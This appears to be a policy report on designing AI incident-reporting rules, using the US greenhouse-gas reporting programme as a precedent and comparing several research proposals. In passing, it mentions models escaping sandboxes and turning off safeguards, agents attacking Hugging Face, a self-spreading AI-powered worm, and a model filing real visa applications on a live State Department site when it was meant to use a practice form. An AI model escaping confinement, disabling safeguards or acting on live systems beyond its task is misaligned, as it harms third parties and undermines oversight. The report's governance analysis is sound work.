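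Some items don't fit any row of the table, because no record could settle them. One is the increase in catastrophic risk that the state laws require developers to judge. The rule could instead require developers to report the underlying facts and leave the judgement to officials. Arnold and Llerena list facts that would help, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the developer gave the model, which safeguards it had turned off, whether anything similar had happened before, and how much effort it took to stop the incident.

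### The greenhouse-gas precedent

The US greenhouse-gas reporting programme is a useful test of these responses because EPA let companies begin with imperfect measurements. Factories and fuel suppliers had to monitor their emissions from the start of 2010, but some did not yet have the required equipment.

For the first three months, they could use "best available monitoring methods". They still had to use the rule's formulas, but they could get the inputs from company records or engineering calculations. A factory without the right fuel meter, for example, might have worked out its fuel use from its invoices.

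According to EPA's request form, a company that wanted to keep using the allowance after 31 March 2010 had to apply by 28 January and show that circumstances at its site kept it from reasonably getting the equipment installed and working. No extension could go beyond 31 December 2010.

The rest of the programme changed more than this timetable suggests. EPA's *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2010), published that December, clarified parts of the rule, corrected errors, and allowed simpler calculations for some sources. Ten days later, EPA's *Interim Final Regulation Deferring the Reporting Date for Certain Data Elements* (2010) postponed the reporting of inputs to the emission formulas until the end of August 2011. The agency had received comments about which of the data it would keep confidential.

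A rule of November 2010 gave oil and gas companies their own allowance to use best available methods for a limited period. By April 2011, EPA had agreed to reconsider the allowance's terms after receiving requests to do so (EPA, 2011). In September, EPA's *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2011) extended the period. EPA also gave a similar allowance to a group of importers and exporters that started monitoring in 2011, according to the rule's text on the compliance site J. J. Keller. Their allowance lasted until 30 June, three months longer than the original group's.

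This history supports accepting estimates at first, as long as everyone uses the same formula and has to justify needing more time. It also shows that a temporary allowance can last longer than planned in an industry where measurement is difficult. It doesn't settle whether to study records before starting, because EPA might have avoided some of its corrections with more preparation, but it was able to start with an imperfect rule and repair it.

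Estimates can replace missing measurements more easily in compute reports than in incident reports. A developer that didn't measure utilisation can estimate it from other training records, just as a factory can estimate its fuel use from invoices. If a developer deleted an agent's transcript, it may have no way to estimate what the agent did. A rule can therefore accept imprecise compute totals at first, but it needs to require developers to preserve incident records from the first day.

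### Where the main proposals differ

Several groups of researchers have made detailed suggestions for improving AI incident reports. They largely agree that governments need more information, but differ over how to get candid reports and what officials should do with them.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara published in September 2026, has seven recommendations:

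1. Extend mandatory reports to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly.
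7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Most of the other recommendations depend on the one about data preservation. An independent investigator needs transcripts, and officials can't check whether a fix worked without a record of the original failure. A records study could supply the details of the data preservation recommendation, such as how long developers should keep each kind of log. Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face, which could not tell whose agents had attacked it.

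Arnold and Llerena also want reports about unreleased models but would choose reportable events differently. They would include information likely to change what officials or the public believe about risk, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard. Harm, deception or loss of control could be enough to trigger a report but would not be necessary. They would reserve the narrow categories in today's laws for more demanding disclosures.

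To avoid a constant stream of urgent reports, they suggest periodic reports for many events and the fastest deadlines for only a small number of severe cases. A California law, quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, already requires large developers to send a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer of them or make them less thorough.

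Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They identify seven choices that the designer of a system has to make:

- whether its goal is to learn from failures or hold companies accountable
- who sends and receives the reports
- whether it covers safety, rights or security
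- how close to actual harm an event must come
- whether reporting is mandatory
- who can find out who made the report
- what the recipient does next

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite choices. Few people will voluntarily report their mistakes to an agency that might fine them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for sharing lessons and another in which citizens' reports can lead to an audit.

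GovAI's plan would combine more of this in one regime, which would protect early reports and require investigations and follow-up. That could work if companies were protected only from penalties for the mistakes they reported, and not from penalties for hiding evidence or ignoring required repairs. But companies might still worry about lawsuits. Aviation makes candour easier by letting pilots send safety reports to NASA instead of the regulator. NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees the reports. Removing those details would be much less effective for AI, since a report about an advanced model's training run could come from only a few companies.

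Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from more than one kind of source. They cite a study estimating that the US aviation regulator's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one main system. Staff at the Air Traffic Organization contributed 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that other sources had also reported. For AI, a victim's report could similarly give the time of a break-in, and the developer's report could identify the model.

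Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want this wider coverage to include systems that leading developers don't control. They cite a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models, running on local computers, powered a worm that adapted as it spread between devices. A company that releases a model for anyone to download won't normally have logs of what people do with it. A study of a dozen large organisations would therefore provide little evidence about whether anyone could report such an incident.

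Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues focus on making California's existing law work. They see the law as a source of evidence for later policies, with companies choosing their own safety practices and government bodies checking the results. They argue that early choices, including which companies the law covers and how officials sort incident reports, will shape how the state manages risk for years. The questions on the first reporting form therefore matter more than they might seem to.

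### Whether to wait for a study

Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, but if they delay, people remain exposed to serious risks.

The main reason to study records before writing a reporting form is that a bad form is hard to replace. Companies build software and assign staff to fill it in, and changing a definition later makes old and new figures difficult to compare. A vague question can also produce answers that look precise, which officials mistake for facts. For example, two developers might both report "12 control incidents" when one counted agents and the other counted software flaws.

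But waiting also has serious drawbacks. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how one of Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August 2026. It was supposed to fill in a practice form, which failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic disclosed the episode in October, so a six-month study that started in early May would still have been under way. The Dutch effort to combine two business surveys took years, and AI developers could replace their logging systems several times in that time.

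Companies could also use a study to delay regulation by asking for more interviews whenever the results looked inconvenient. A voluntary study with no deadline would be especially easy to stall.

A short pilot alongside an interim rule would avoid most of these problems. The interim rule could require companies to file a simple notice of any serious incident and to preserve specified records for six months, or until an investigation ended. Meanwhile, researchers could spend three months on interviews and one on timed exercises, then publish their findings. The regulator would then have two months to revise the form before the interim rule expired. If it missed that deadline, the duty to preserve records could continue so that companies did not start deleting evidence.

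Under this arrangement, developers would have to keep some records that turned out to be useless, and transcripts can contain personal data. Limiting the first preservation duty to training and evaluation would exclude most customers' conversations. Developers might also be less frank with researchers once a reporting duty was in force, which is a good reason to have someone other than the enforcement agency run the pilot.

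Policymakers have opportunities to try this. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's new AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that several bipartisan bills in Congress would impose requirements, including incident reports, but none has become law. New York could also use its guidance and online portal to test questions, although the law's four required items would still apply.

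### Whether agencies can use the reports

A well-designed form is of little use if the regulator has no time to read the reports, and the system for submitting them also has to work. In March 2011, the EPA postponed its first deadline for greenhouse-gas reports to 30 September, partly because its electronic reporting system needed more work and partly so that companies could test it first (EPA, 2011). AI regulators could also test their systems by asking developers to submit a fictional incident before the first real deadline.

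For near misses, it would make sense to start with periodic totals and a small sample of detailed reports. If five large developers each sent a quarterly summary, an agency would receive 20 summaries a year. If they sent 20,000 individual reports a year and an official spent an hour on each, reading them would take about ten full-time staff. Seriously investigating any of those reports would take far more than an additional hour.

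Expertise may be harder to find than time. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha and colleagues examined whether disclosure rules and other common proposals for AI were technically and institutionally feasible. They cautioned that a disclosure duty can achieve little if the agency lacks the knowledge to check what companies disclose. For example, a regulator that can't reproduce a compute calculation has to accept the developer's total.

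The Institute for Security and Technology raises a similar concern about a proposed federal requirement for testing models before release. The federal testing centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the centre's staff and tools would limit the requirement's effect. Limited capacity is less of a problem for incident reports, because an unread report stays on file. But if officials take a year to read a report, it can't help them prevent incidents in the meantime.

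The states have started building some capacity. New York has launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state's new office review companies' safety frameworks. The Paypers reports that the centre is backed by $55 million in donations and capital. Michael Chen, one of Singer's co-authors, now works at the California office that receives incident reports.

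A country without a reporting system could start small. Shaffer Shane proposed that the UK's technology department build the capacity to monitor and investigate AI incidents, possibly with a pilot database that would focus first on the most urgent gap. Such a pilot would test the government's record-keeping as well as the companies'.

Agencies also need permission to share what they learn. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of internal use, because the most alarming findings may concern national security, which state offices usually lack the resources to handle. They note that the EU AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. Under such an agreement with the United States, European authorities might tell American officials about an incident at an American developer.
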